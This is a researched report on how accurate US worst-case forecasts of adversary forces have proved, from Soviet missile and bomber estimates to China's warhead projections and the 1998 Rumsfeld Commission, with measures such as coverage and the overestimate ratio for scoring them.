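# How Accurate Are Pessimistic Forecasts of an Adversary's Capabilities?

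## What worst-case forecasts are and how they can be checked

In December 1957, two months after the first Soviet satellite launch, US intelligence agencies estimated how soon the Soviet Union could field intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they estimated that it could have 500 within two or at most three years of its first ten, which meant roughly mid-1961. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, makes this comparison in his history *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and attributes the error to thin evidence and assumptions that leaned toward the worst case.

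A worst-case forecast is an estimate of the most dangerous outcome its makers judge plausible, rather than the one they think most likely. Governments use these forecasts to decide how many weapons to buy and how urgently. Some also ask a dissenting agency, an outside panel or a red team whether the official forecast is too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough. Forecasts about artificial intelligence now raise a similar question about how much weight to give a warning that a dangerous capability will arrive sooner than most experts expect. One way to answer it is to look at how earlier warnings turned out. Many of the best-documented ones concern the Soviet Union, because they can now be checked against archives and official post-mortems.

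### Estimates, capabilities and intentions

The 1957 paper is one of the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), a series of written forecasts, agreed among the US intelligence agencies, that began in 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), terms of reference are circulated among the agencies, and one or more analysts then write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies work through the draft together, often slowly, before the agency heads consider the result with the Director of National Intelligence. An NIE covers only foreign developments and does not compare US forces with foreign ones.

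A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) can contain a most-likely estimate, a worst-case estimate, or a mix of the two that the reader has to separate. CIA analysts gave both kinds in a single passage of May 1961. Their best guess was that the Soviet Union would probably have 200 to 400 operational ICBM launchers by mid-1964, but they added a worst case, that the CIA could not exclude as many as 450 by mid-1963. Garthoff complains that Cold War estimates sometimes included worst-case judgments alongside the likely ones and sometimes substituted them.

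Both kinds of forecast rest on judgments about capability, which is what an adversary is able to do, and intention, which is what it has decided or wishes to do. An agency can get one right and the other wrong. In September 1962 the US agencies knew that Soviet arms were pouring into Cuba, but they concluded that Soviet leaders probably would not station long-range missiles there. The leaders did, and *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent 1964) reviews how the estimators misjudged them. In the 2002 NIE on Iraq, the error was about capability. The agencies wrongly believed that Iraq already had weapons of mass destruction, though the Congressional Research Service finds little reason to doubt that Saddam Hussein still wanted them. In the 2007 NIE on Iran, the agencies assessed capability and intention separately, judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme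 in 2003 and with somewhat less confidence that it was keeping the option open.

An adversary's intentions are usually harder to observe than its capabilities. Garthoff writes that before the Soviet interventions in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, intelligence agencies could follow the troop buildup but could not tell whether Moscow would commit the troops. Worst-case forecasters often avoid this problem by assuming that the adversary will do whatever it can.

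### Three forms of adversarial review

In this report, "adversarial threat review" means any review whose members are assigned or inclined to challenge an official estimate or to think as the adversary would.

In the US system, much of this work falls to the dissenting agency. Sherman Kent's *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976) describes the rules as he knew them from heading the office that drafted the estimates. Each estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, and the other intelligence chiefs could not outvote him. He could not make them agree, so a chief who disagreed wrote a footnote, at almost any length. When an Air Force general interrupted a briefing to object to a finding, President Eisenhower asked whether the objection was in a footnote. It was not, so he had the director withdraw the paper until the agencies had considered the general's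 view. By custom, dissenters were not supposed to point out that their colleagues had since accepted an earlier dissent, which matters to anyone trying to track how accurate the dissents were.

A dissent can be less alarming than the majority view, or more. In 1957 the Joint Staff's intelligence chief held that the Soviet Union had not yet begun flight-testing ICBMs, because he believed the two rockets fired that summer were satellite trials. The Army's intelligence chief expected the first missile to have a shorter range than his colleagues did. Air Force intelligence argued in 1960 that Soviet leaders sought decisive military superiority, and repeated this in most National Intelligence Estimates on the subject for the next thirty years.

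A panel of people from outside the agencies can also read the classified evidence and write a rival estimate, as the panels known as Team B did in 1976 for Soviet strategic forces. The members have no earlier official judgments of their own to defend, but whoever picks them has a good deal of influence over their conclusions.

A red team plays the adversary. The name comes from US military simulations of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Many red teams now work in computer security, where they try to break into an organisation's network with its permission and then report how they did it. A team that gets in has proved that an attack can succeed against those defences, but not how likely a real adversary is to try, so its results are evidence about capability much more than intention.

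### The argument from prudence

Garthoff reports that intelligence officers offered the worst case because underestimating the most threatening case could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it, they believed, would only mean some extra insurance. He adds that nobody explicitly asked whether US policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging.

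Policymakers reasoned in much the same way. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, said that planners had to be conservative about both an aggressor's capabilities and its intentions, and assume "a worst plausible case". His figures give a rough idea of how much this assumption added to the US arsenal. US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry. Much of the margin was there so that enough weapons would survive a Soviet first strike.

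If the officer who writes an estimate sets it high out of caution, and the planner who reads it then adds a margin, they count the same caution twice, so the planner cannot tell how much of the final figure comes from evidence.

Garthoff's own, more basic objection is that the argument treats the adversary's forces as a fixed quantity. But Soviet programmes were in part reactions to American ones. US estimates shaped US forces, which could in turn affect what the Soviet Union built. An overestimate might therefore raise the risk that the extra forces were meant to insure against, as well as costing money.

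Even where the argument holds, it supports preparing for the worst case but gives no reason to think that case is likely. Someone who forecasts on this principle should expect to overestimate the adversary's capabilities most of the time.

### Coverage and the overestimate ratio

A worst-case forecast can therefore be too high without having failed, so checking these forecasts takes more than one measure of error. Coverage is how often the outcome stayed within the worst-case bound. The overestimate ratio is the forecast figure divided by the figure later observed, so a ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low. Two pairs of figures from Garthoff, with the top of each official range taken as the bound, show how the measures differ.

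| Forecast | Upper figure | Observed | Overestimate ratio | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, made in 1957 | 500 | 4 | 125 | Yes |
| Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, made in 1964 | 700 | 1,371 | 0.51 | No |

Coverage is one out of two. The 1957 figure stayed above the outcome but was too high to be much use to a planner. The 1964 figure was far closer in proportion, but the outcome exceeded it, so it failed as a worst-case bound. Even the Air Force, usually the gloomiest agency, had forecast no more than 900. The average of the two ratios is about 63, which describes neither forecast, so ratios are better reported one by one or by their median. Coverage and the ratio also work as checks on each other, because a forecaster can get perfect coverage by naming an enormous number, but the ratio will then show how far the forecast overshot.

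### Three obstacles to scoring

Some statements in the estimates are worded so that no outcome could refute them. In December 1950, during the Korean War, the agencies wrote that they could not disregard the possibility that the Soviet Union had already decided on general war. No general war came, but that did not refute the statement, which asserted only a possibility. Half of the CIA passage of May 1961 has the same weakness. Its probable range of 200 to 400 launchers can be checked, and it was correct, since Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965, just inside the range. But no outcome could show whether the analysts were right not to exclude 450. "Up to" is a little better than "could", because a larger outcome would refute it, but an outcome of zero would not.

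The figure of 500 missiles has the same problem. The agencies wrote in 1957 that the missiles "could probably be produced" at the necessary rate. In August 1958 they replaced that paper with *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department has since published. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily to measure Soviet capacity, not to estimate probable stockpiles. On that reading, four missiles do not contradict 500. But that reading is too kind to the 1957 paper, in which the agencies also said they believed the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. An official who put the two statements together would have taken 500 as a forecast.

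Many forecasts also depend on a decision the adversary has yet to make. The forecast of 500 missiles depended on the Soviet Union building as fast as it could, perhaps in a "crash" programme. Soviet leaders chose instead to wait for a better second-generation missile, and deployed only a handful of the bulky first model. By about 1960 the agencies themselves, in a later *National Intelligence Estimate* from the State Department's collection, described Soviet missile development as orderly and not as a crash effort. The claim about capacity was therefore never tested, and nobody knows how many missiles Soviet factories could have turned out by 1961. An assessor can still score the agencies' claim about Soviet intentions, which was wrong.

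The 1958 paper also cautioned that, although each future missile or space programme looked feasible by itself, competition from other weapons, production trouble or a change in Soviet policy might slow or halt some of them. The agencies gave the earliest possible dates for a series of space flights but doubted that the Soviet Union could meet all of them. The same caution applies to worst-case forecasts generally, because worst cases that are each plausible can add up to an implausible total.

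A forecast is hardest to check when someone acts on it and so changes the outcome. Kent describes an estimate of February 1956 on the likely effects of sending US arms to Israel. All the intelligence chiefs expected strong and united Arab opposition. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, agreed if the shipment was substantial, but thought there was an even chance of avoiding the most serious consequences if the arms were moderate in amount and largely defensive. Kent concludes that there is no answer to who was right. The United States sent no arms, possibly because of the majority's warning.

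Treaties have a similar effect on the figures. In the late 1960s the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for antiballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. A 1972 treaty and a 1974 protocol then limited it to 100. The overestimate ratio against that limit is 70, but this reflects diplomacy as well as forecasting, and nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without the agreement. Counting such a forecast as a plain error penalises a warning that may have done some good, but there is no evidence for counting it as a success either. It is better to mark these cases and leave them out of the averages.

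### A selective record

The agencies once tried to score their estimates systematically. Under Kent and his deputy, Abbot Smith, they compared old judgments with later events in a series of "validity studies", which covered more than 200 estimates between 1955 and 1962, according to *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (2016). Kent recalled that the method worked for things like economic growth or the date of a new weapon, but much less well for anything harder to measure. Often they could check an old estimate only against a newer one. He and his colleagues were relieved when the studies lapsed. Smith conceded in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that when people asked about the agencies' score, his answer was usually vague and unconvincing.

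Historians have no full record of forecasts and their outcomes, so they work largely from cases that became famous or that the government has released. The famous cases tend to be errors that caused public alarm, such as the "missile gap", the fear around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs. Garthoff lists other mistakes of the 1950s that never became public issues. In these, the agencies erred in both directions, expecting too few medium bombers, for example, and too many submarines. A list of errors also leaves out the forecasts that came true, so it cannot show how often the agencies were right.

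Secrecy makes the record even less complete. Reviewers removed text from the copy of the 1957 missile estimate that the CIA cleared for release in 2011. Kent mentions four special estimates from the early 1950s that the usual inventories omit, and he could remember only two of them by the time he wrote his account.

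## How many weapons an adversary will have

Forecasts of weapon numbers are among the easiest to check, because someone can eventually count the missiles and bombers. US forecasts of Soviet forces were often wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the number of weapons that could reach the United States and greatly underestimated the number that could reach only Europe and Asia. In the 1960s they underestimated both. Much of the error came from how the agencies put their forecasts together.

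### How analysts build a force forecast

Analysts start with the weapons they have observed, such as aircraft on airfields or missile launchers under construction. They then estimate how many more the adversary's factories could produce by the date in question. They can't infer from either figure how many the adversary will choose to build, so they assume a "requirement", the number of weapons they think its planners want. The less they can observe, the more the forecast depends on this assumption.

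In the 1950s, analysts could observe very little. In the introduction to a collection of its old estimates, the CIA (1996) says the evidence was often scanty, inconclusive or misleading, and that policymakers most wanted comprehensive analysis when usable evidence was scarcest.

American analysts overestimated how many tanker aircraft the Soviet Union would acquire. Soviet jet bombers had trouble reaching the United States and returning. American planners would have refuelled them in the air, so the analysts assumed that Soviet planners would do the same. In 1954 the analysts expected as many as 850 tankers by 1959, although, as Garthoff points out, the Soviet Air Force had no experience of aerial refuelling. In 1956 they still expected 350 to 400 by 1960 or 1961, but the Soviet Union acquired about 70.

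Better observation helps only up to a point, because nobody can photograph a launcher before work on it starts. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) estimated that the Soviet Union needed about a year and a half to finish an ICBM launcher and about two and a half years for the launchers on a submarine. When a force is growing, work has therefore not yet started on much of what it will have in five years, and analysts have to rely on what they think the adversary wants.

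In a November 1961 estimate, which Garthoff reprints, the agencies wrote that Soviet leaders might want to be able to destroy US nuclear forces before they could be launched, or only to hit cities and industry, or something in between. A few hundred well-protected missiles might be enough to threaten the cities. Destroying the US forces would take many more, and the number would rise as those forces grew.

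The table compares some of the main forecasts with what happened. It shows the top of the range where the agencies gave one. The figures come from Garthoff, except for the count of 340 ICBMs, which the Pentagon published and Wohlstetter quotes.

| Forecast | Made in | Upper figure | Observed | Overestimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 800 | 150, plus 50 as tankers | 5.3 (4.0 with the tankers) |
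| Tankers by 1959 | 1954 | 850 | about 70 | 12 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 | 1957 | 500 | 4 | 125 |
| ICBMs by mid-1966 (Air Force) | 1961 | 1,450 | 340 in October 1966 | at least 4.3 |
| Medium bombers by 1958 | 1954–57 | about 700 | over 1,400 in 1960 | below 0.5 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 1960 | 250 | 709 in 1964 | 0.35 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1964 | 700 | 1,371 | 0.51 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970 (Air Force) | 1964 | 900 | 1,371 | 0.66 |

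When errors are measured as ratios, the overestimates look much worse than the underestimates, partly because a ratio magnifies an error when the actual number is small. The 1957 forecast was 496 missiles too high, while the agencies' 1964 forecast was 671 too low, which is a larger error for anyone who has to plan against the missiles.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The Air Force supplied the projections of 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, and at first the CIA and the other agencies accepted them. The figures caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". CIA analysts then studied Soviet aircraft factories, partly through photographs from U-2 spy planes, and by 1958 the agencies had lowered the forecast.

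*National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) says they could have learned from this how limited Soviet missile production might be. Instead, they extrapolated from American industry's capacity and predicted that Soviet factories would eventually produce 500 missiles a year.

The "missile gap" that followed lasted until 1961. As late as August 1960, the agencies expected up to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, but the force levelled off at 209 that year. Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates, with the State Department and the Joint Staff not far below. The CIA's estimates were in the upper middle of the range, and those of the Army and Navy were much lower and much closer to the truth.

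These differences came partly from how the agencies read the same evidence. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period. The Air Force concluded that the missile had no remaining problems and that deployment was already under way. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected, correctly, that the designers had run into trouble. A pause in testing fits a worst-case forecast as easily as a reassuring one, so the Air Force had no need to revise its figures.

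In June 1961 the Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966. The Soviet Union did not have that many until 1971, so the forecast was more than four times too high or, less damningly, five years early. The Air Force deserves little credit for the eventual total, because by 1964 it had abandoned that forecast and expected no more than 900 by mid-1970.

### Weapons for Europe and Asia

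During the same years, the agencies underestimated the number of weapons that could reach Europe and Asia but not North America. They thought the force of jet medium bombers would level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size.

The agencies at first underestimated how many medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers the Soviet Union would build, then corrected their forecasts in steps. In 1960 they put the Soviet requirement at 250 launchers and expected the number to reach that level by mid-1961 and stay there. The forecast for mid-1961 was about right, since in June they estimated that there were 225. But the Soviet Union kept building, and the agencies raised their ceiling to 300, then 450, then 650. In March 1963 they predicted 700 to 750, and the total reached 709. That forecast required little guesswork because they could already see about 600 finished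 launchers and 75 more under construction.

Garthoff blames both errors on mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary sees its needs as one's own planners would. American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons and regarded shorter-range ones as "peripheral". But the US and NATO nuclear forces stationed close to Soviet borders were a central concern for Soviet leaders. In October 1963 the agencies admitted they had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union gave shorter-range weapons such priority, and suggested that its strategic thinking might be lagging behind.

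Wohlstetter calculates that the forecast for 1963 underestimated medium- and intermediate-range launchers by roughly as much as it overestimated ICBMs. The forecast would therefore have seemed accurate to anyone who checked only the total number of missiles.

### What satellite photography changed

Before satellites, the agencies depended on U-2 flights that covered only part of the Soviet Union. In a comment published with Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Joseph Alsop, the journalist who coined the phrase "missile gap", compared their task to working out the geography of Connecticut from photographs of Greenwich. He recalled that by October 1960 about 70 percent of those involved doubted there would be a gap and about 30 percent still feared one, and neither side had proof.

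Satellite photographs largely settled the matter in 1961. The agencies could now count the weapons in place and see what was being built. By the middle of the decade, according to the CIA, they were rapidly getting better at describing the current force and predicting what it would look like a few years later. In October 1963 they correctly forecast the number of ICBMs through 1965.

Their longer-range forecasts were now too low. In 1963 they expected 400 to 700 ICBMs by 1969, and there were 858. A year later they gave the same range for mid-1970, when the Soviet Union had 1,371. In 1965 they expected at most 1,000 by mid-1975, and in 1966 at most 1,200 by mid-1976. By then arms control agreements had capped the force at 1,601, above both forecasts. Their 1970 range of 1,350 to 2,100 was the first to contain this figure, but Garthoff considers it too broad to have been of much use.

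The photographs could not show what Soviet leaders wanted, so the agencies assumed that they wanted to deter an attack and that a few hundred missiles would do. In 1964 the agencies wrote, without dissent, that they did not believe the Soviet Union would try to match the United States in the number of missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for the next four years. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs.

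This was mirror-imaging too. Many American strategists thought a few hundred missiles were enough, so they expected Soviet leaders to think the same. An analyst who had assumed that the Soviet Union would copy the force the United States had actually built would have made a more accurate forecast.

Mirror-imaging can therefore make forecasts too high or too low, so adding or subtracting a standard margin can't correct for it. In 1968, James Schlesinger, later US Secretary of Defense, made the related argument that the same flawed picture of the adversary lay behind both the fear of Soviet dominance in the 1950s and the expectation of Soviet restraint in the 1960s (Balzer, 2024).

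### Wohlstetter's case that estimates ran low

By the early 1970s many critics of US arms spending believed that the Pentagon regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and then built weapons to match the exaggeration. To check this, Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, collected the long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber forces that US Secretaries of Defense had made in their annual statements to Congress since 1962. He left out short-term predictions that mostly covered launchers already under construction. By mid-1972 he could compare 51 predictions with the outcomes.

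The Soviet force turned out larger than the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and larger than the top of it in 42. Wohlstetter gives these averages for each type of weapon:

| Soviet force | Predictions | Average ratio, middle of range | Average ratio, top of range | Cases where the top reached the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3 |
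| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 2 |

Coverage was therefore 9 out of 51, or 18 percent, which is very poor for figures that were supposed to be cautious. The Secretary had assured Congress that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the National Intelligence Estimates.

Even these ratios make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because a forecast of the total force includes weapons that already exist. If an adversary has 500 missiles and a forecaster predicts 600, an outcome of 800 gives a ratio of 0.75, even though the forecaster expected 100 new missiles and there were 300. Wohlstetter roughly corrected for this by excluding launchers already finished or under construction. By that measure, the Soviet Union added on average three times as many ICBMs as the middle of the predicted range implied, and about twice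 as many submarine-launched missiles. Nearly all of the error came from launchers not yet under construction, since estimates of how many launchers already under construction would be finished by a given date were on average only 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine-launched missiles.

The result is strong evidence against the belief that officials always overestimated. It is much weaker evidence that they usually underestimated, mainly because the first predictions Wohlstetter examined date from 1962, just after the missile gap had proved false. He treated the gap as an exception that lasted about three years, but the agencies had been overestimating Soviet tankers since 1954 and heavy bombers since 1955. If he had started then, his record would have included several years of large overestimates of intercontinental weapons, along with the underestimates of medium-range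 ones.

The 51 predictions are also not 51 separate tests, because they concern four types of weapon, many of them overlap in time, and the Secretaries made most of them on similar assumptions about what the Soviet Union wanted. One wrong assumption, repeated every year, can produce a long run of errors in the same direction.

Wohlstetter also counted only offensive weapons, so he left out the large overestimates of Soviet missile defences. In a comment on Wohlstetter's second article, Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, recalled that one forecast from the early 1960s was for 8,000 interceptors or more. He thought the forecast had helped to change the outcome. The United States put several warheads on each missile partly to get through the expected defences, which made the defences less worthwhile to build.

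A writer in The New York Review of Books used the same scare over missile defences to argue the opposite, that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the official "worst case". Either side could find many examples to support its view by choosing the right weapon and years.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, who also replied to Wohlstetter, complained that he had attacked a straw man, since hardly anyone believed that officials always overestimated. Wohlstetter himself concluded only that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate "and sometimes even get it right". The longer record supports that conclusion, but not a general rule that worst-case forecasts are too low.

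### Soviet warheads, 1978 to 1985

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers, which made launchers much easier to forecast. The uncertainty shifted to the number of warheads, because a missile could now carry several, each aimed at a different target. An arsenal could therefore grow without new silos for a satellite to photograph.

Forecasts of Soviet warheads tended to be high from 1970 to 1977, but the true number stayed within the predicted range. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in the range was higher than the number the Soviet Union deployed. Garthoff takes this finding largely from the CIA's 1989 review of its own record.

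Part of the reason was political. The United States never ratified the SALT II arms control treaty of 1979, and analysts then assumed that its limits would not apply. They also described several possible future Soviet forces, including one that exceeded the existing limits, and treated them all as equally valid. Readers could easily get the impression that the build-up was much larger than it was.

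*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008) reports that some projections had the Soviet Union deploying as many as 14,000 warheads on its ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union had 6,000 intercontinental warheads of all kinds in 1980 and 10,700 in 1990.

The forecasts of 1978 to 1985 have perfect coverage but were still bad. An optimistic planner who used the lowest official figure would have overestimated the Soviet force every time, so the bottom of a range is worth checking as well as the top.

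### China's nuclear arsenal

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, so forecasts of it can only be checked against later estimates. The older US forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, projected 818 Chinese warheads by 1994, a number China has still not reached. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon's estimate then passed 400 in 2022 and 500 in 2023, so the 1999 forecast was only two or three years early.

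In 2011, a study of China's military tunnels by Georgetown University professor Phillip Karber and his students suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads. The usual high estimate was 400. The students used Chinese television, newspapers, blogs and Google Earth as well as more traditional documents, according to Fox Business' *China's Nuclear Arsenal 'Many Times Larger' Than Previously Thought*. Karber asked why China would need 3,000 miles of tunnels to protect only about 300 warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) replied that a government sufficiently afraid of attack might dig that much to protect a small force.

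The Georgetown study also argued from an assumed requirement, but its figure of 3,000 warheads could be checked against China's supply of fissile material. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that an arsenal of that size would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium. China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. The study had also counted missiles that were not nuclear. Kristensen estimated that China had about 240 warheads, less than a twelfth of the Georgetown figure. Zhang, in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, likewise put the arsenal at a few hundred and criticised the study for extrapolating from decades-old estimates.

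China's arsenal then began to grow quickly, and for a few years the Pentagon's forecasts lagged behind. In November 2021 it forecast 700 warheads by 2027 and as many as 1,000 by 2030. In 2022 it also forecast about 1,500 by 2035. In its 2023 report it counted more than 500 and said the build-up was exceeding its earlier projections, according to Defense Daily's *China's Nuclear Warhead Buildup Exceeding Previous Projections, New DoD Report Says*. By mid-2024 it counted more than 600, about 400 more than in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (2024).

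Growth has since slowed. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It had already dropped its 2035 forecast from its reports. In July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 620 warheads. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had given the same figure in June.

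The forecast of 700 by 2027 could therefore still prove nearly right. The forecast of 1,000 by 2030 looks harder to meet. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) reports that the Stockholm institute thinks China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. China had 620 at the start of 2026, so it would have to add 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the beginning of 2030, or 76 a year to reach it by the end. It has managed that pace before: the Pentagon's count rose by about 100 in the year to mid-2024.

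Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the 2019 to 2023 growth rate into the future. This avoids guessing what Chinese leaders want, but it assumes they will keep building at the same speed. If much of the recent growth was in warheads for three new missile silo fields, growth could slow once China has enough to fill them.

The current count is also partly an estimate. Satellite images show the silos, but Kristensen and colleagues reach a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to them. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon believes China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. An error about what is in the silos would affect both the forecast and the figure used to check it.

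In November 2026 President Trump said of China's arsenal, "They'll catch us within 10 years", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons 'hot and heavy'*. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. To match that in ten years, China would have to add about 300 a year, three times the largest annual increase the Pentagon has reported. It would also need more nuclear material. Kristensen and colleagues judge that its stocks might be enough for about 1,000 warheads by around 2030, but not for the thousands more needed for parity.

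## When a new weapon will be ready

How many missiles an adversary will have in ten years depends partly on when it starts to deploy them. US analysts have put that date too early more often than too late. The best-known exception is the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came almost four years before the date they thought most likely.

### From first test to full deployment

Analysts estimate when a missile will be ready from the steps its makers still have to take. Engineers test the engines on the ground and then fly the missile, usually many times. Factories start series production, builders prepare launch sites and crews train. The missile reaches initial operational capability when the first units are ready to use it, but equipping the rest of the force may take years. An analyst who sees one of these steps can estimate when the later ones will happen from how long they took in earlier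 programmes.

If a weapon has not yet gone through a necessary development step, that is also evidence about when it will be ready. In autumn 1961 the Soviet Union tested two very powerful nuclear devices. In an estimate that Garthoff reprints, the US agencies thought the Soviets might soon have a few handmade weapons of this kind, but that series production would probably take a year or more. They also expected Soviet engineers to fly their first ICBM with a modified dummy nose cone before fitting it with such a warhead.

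This method works best once flight tests have begun. In a February 1976 internal review of ten years of estimates of Soviet strategic forces, three analysts found that the agencies had usually worked out a new weapon's main features soon after testing started and well before the first units were ready. Before the first flight, an estimated date rests mostly on the assumptions that the adversary wants the weapon, has started work on it and will develop it at a normal speed.

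Forecasters also have to estimate how fast the adversary will deploy the weapon. Suppose they expect a missile to be ready in 1978 and the adversary to deploy 50 launchers a year from then on, for a total of 350 by 1985. If the missile is two years late and the adversary deploys only 30 launchers a year, it will have 150 by 1985, so two moderate errors will have made the forecast more than double the actual number.

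### The CIA's review of 1989

In April 1989 the CIA checked US forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces against what had happened. Since 1970, US agencies had predicted when 17 weapon systems would reach initial operational capability. The predicted dates were too early for ten systems, accurate for six and too late for one.

If early and late errors were equally likely, at least ten of the eleven errors would be early only about 0.6 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, which they were not, because the same agencies made them on similar assumptions, but it is still hard to attribute the pattern to chance. Some of the errors were also very large. For example, the agencies expected a new Soviet heavy bomber in 1978, but it did not appear until 1988.

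They also expected the Soviet Union to deploy new weapons faster than it did. In 1975 they predicted that it would replace over 90 percent of its intercontinental missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced 56 percent. They overestimated the pace in every estimate from 1974 to 1986, in both the low and high projections. In 1985 they predicted that the Soviet Union would replace virtually all its ICBMs within ten years. By the time of the review, more than a third of that period had passed and only about 10 percent of the force was new.

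The reviewers gave three reasons for the early dates. Analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, Soviet leaders had slowed some programmes to stay within arms control limits, and some weapons had run into serious and expensive technical problems. Deliberate slowdowns and technical problems can only delay a weapon, so an analyst who assumes that a programme will run smoothly is more likely to predict a date that is too early than one that is too late.

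Forecasts of the rate of deployment were wrong for a different reason. After failing to foresee the rapid Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s, analysts used it as their guide and kept expecting another, but the Soviet Union never came close to that pace again. They also tended to expect a weapon's successor too soon, so they predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy the original weapon quickly and then quickly retire it to make room.

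In the mid-1970s the agencies' forecasts of the total number of Soviet warheads were accurate, but the reviewers called this fortuitous. The agencies had expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they did. This roughly cancelled out the error about how fast new missiles would arrive, and hid it for a while.

The reviewers advised the agencies to score their old projections every year and publish the results in the annual estimate. They wanted the agencies to compare each new projection with all those from the previous ten years, because a comparison with last year's alone shows only a small adjustment. An agency that postpones a date by one year every year can be wrong for a decade without noticing. The reviewers also suggested tying the "high" and "low" projections to particular political or economic events. Analysts had given little weight to Soviet economic trouble,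 for instance, which had become important by 1989.

Even regular scoring can miss forecasts of weapons that never arrive. The 1976 reviewers noted that the Soviet Union had not made several advances that analysts had thought necessary or desirable for it, such as submarines quiet enough to follow American ones undetected. An assessor who scores only weapons that entered service will leave out these forecasts and make the agencies look more accurate than they were.

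### The Rumsfeld Commission

After the Cold War, the agencies turned to countries that had no ICBMs. In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1995, they concluded that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire, within 15 years, a missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous US states (all but Alaska and Hawaii). Many Republicans in Congress wanted a national missile defence and thought this estimate far too relaxed. Congress set up a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former Secretary of Defense, to examine the threat again. Republican leaders nominated six members and Democrats three.

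All nine members of the Rumsfeld Commission agreed in the *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision to acquire such a capability". They estimated ten years for Iraq. They added that the United States might not know about a country's decision for several of those years.

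Elsewhere, the commissioners used the same five years for a different event, the first flight of a long-range missile. A country normally needs more time after a first flight to produce a usable weapon. They thought this interval could be very short, because a country that cared little about accuracy or safety could skip most of the testing. North Korea had apparently flown its 1,300 km No Dong missile only once, in 1993, before deploying it and selling it abroad.

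Richard Garwin, a physicist and one of the Democrats' nominees, soon complained that people had misread the findings. In *What we did* (1998), he wrote that the commissioners had judged only that the three countries could build an ICBM within five or ten years if they gave it high enough priority, funded it fully and made good use of foreign help, not that any of them would. He called the differences from the 1995 estimate "more apparent than real". He also opposed the missile defence that others used the findings to promote.

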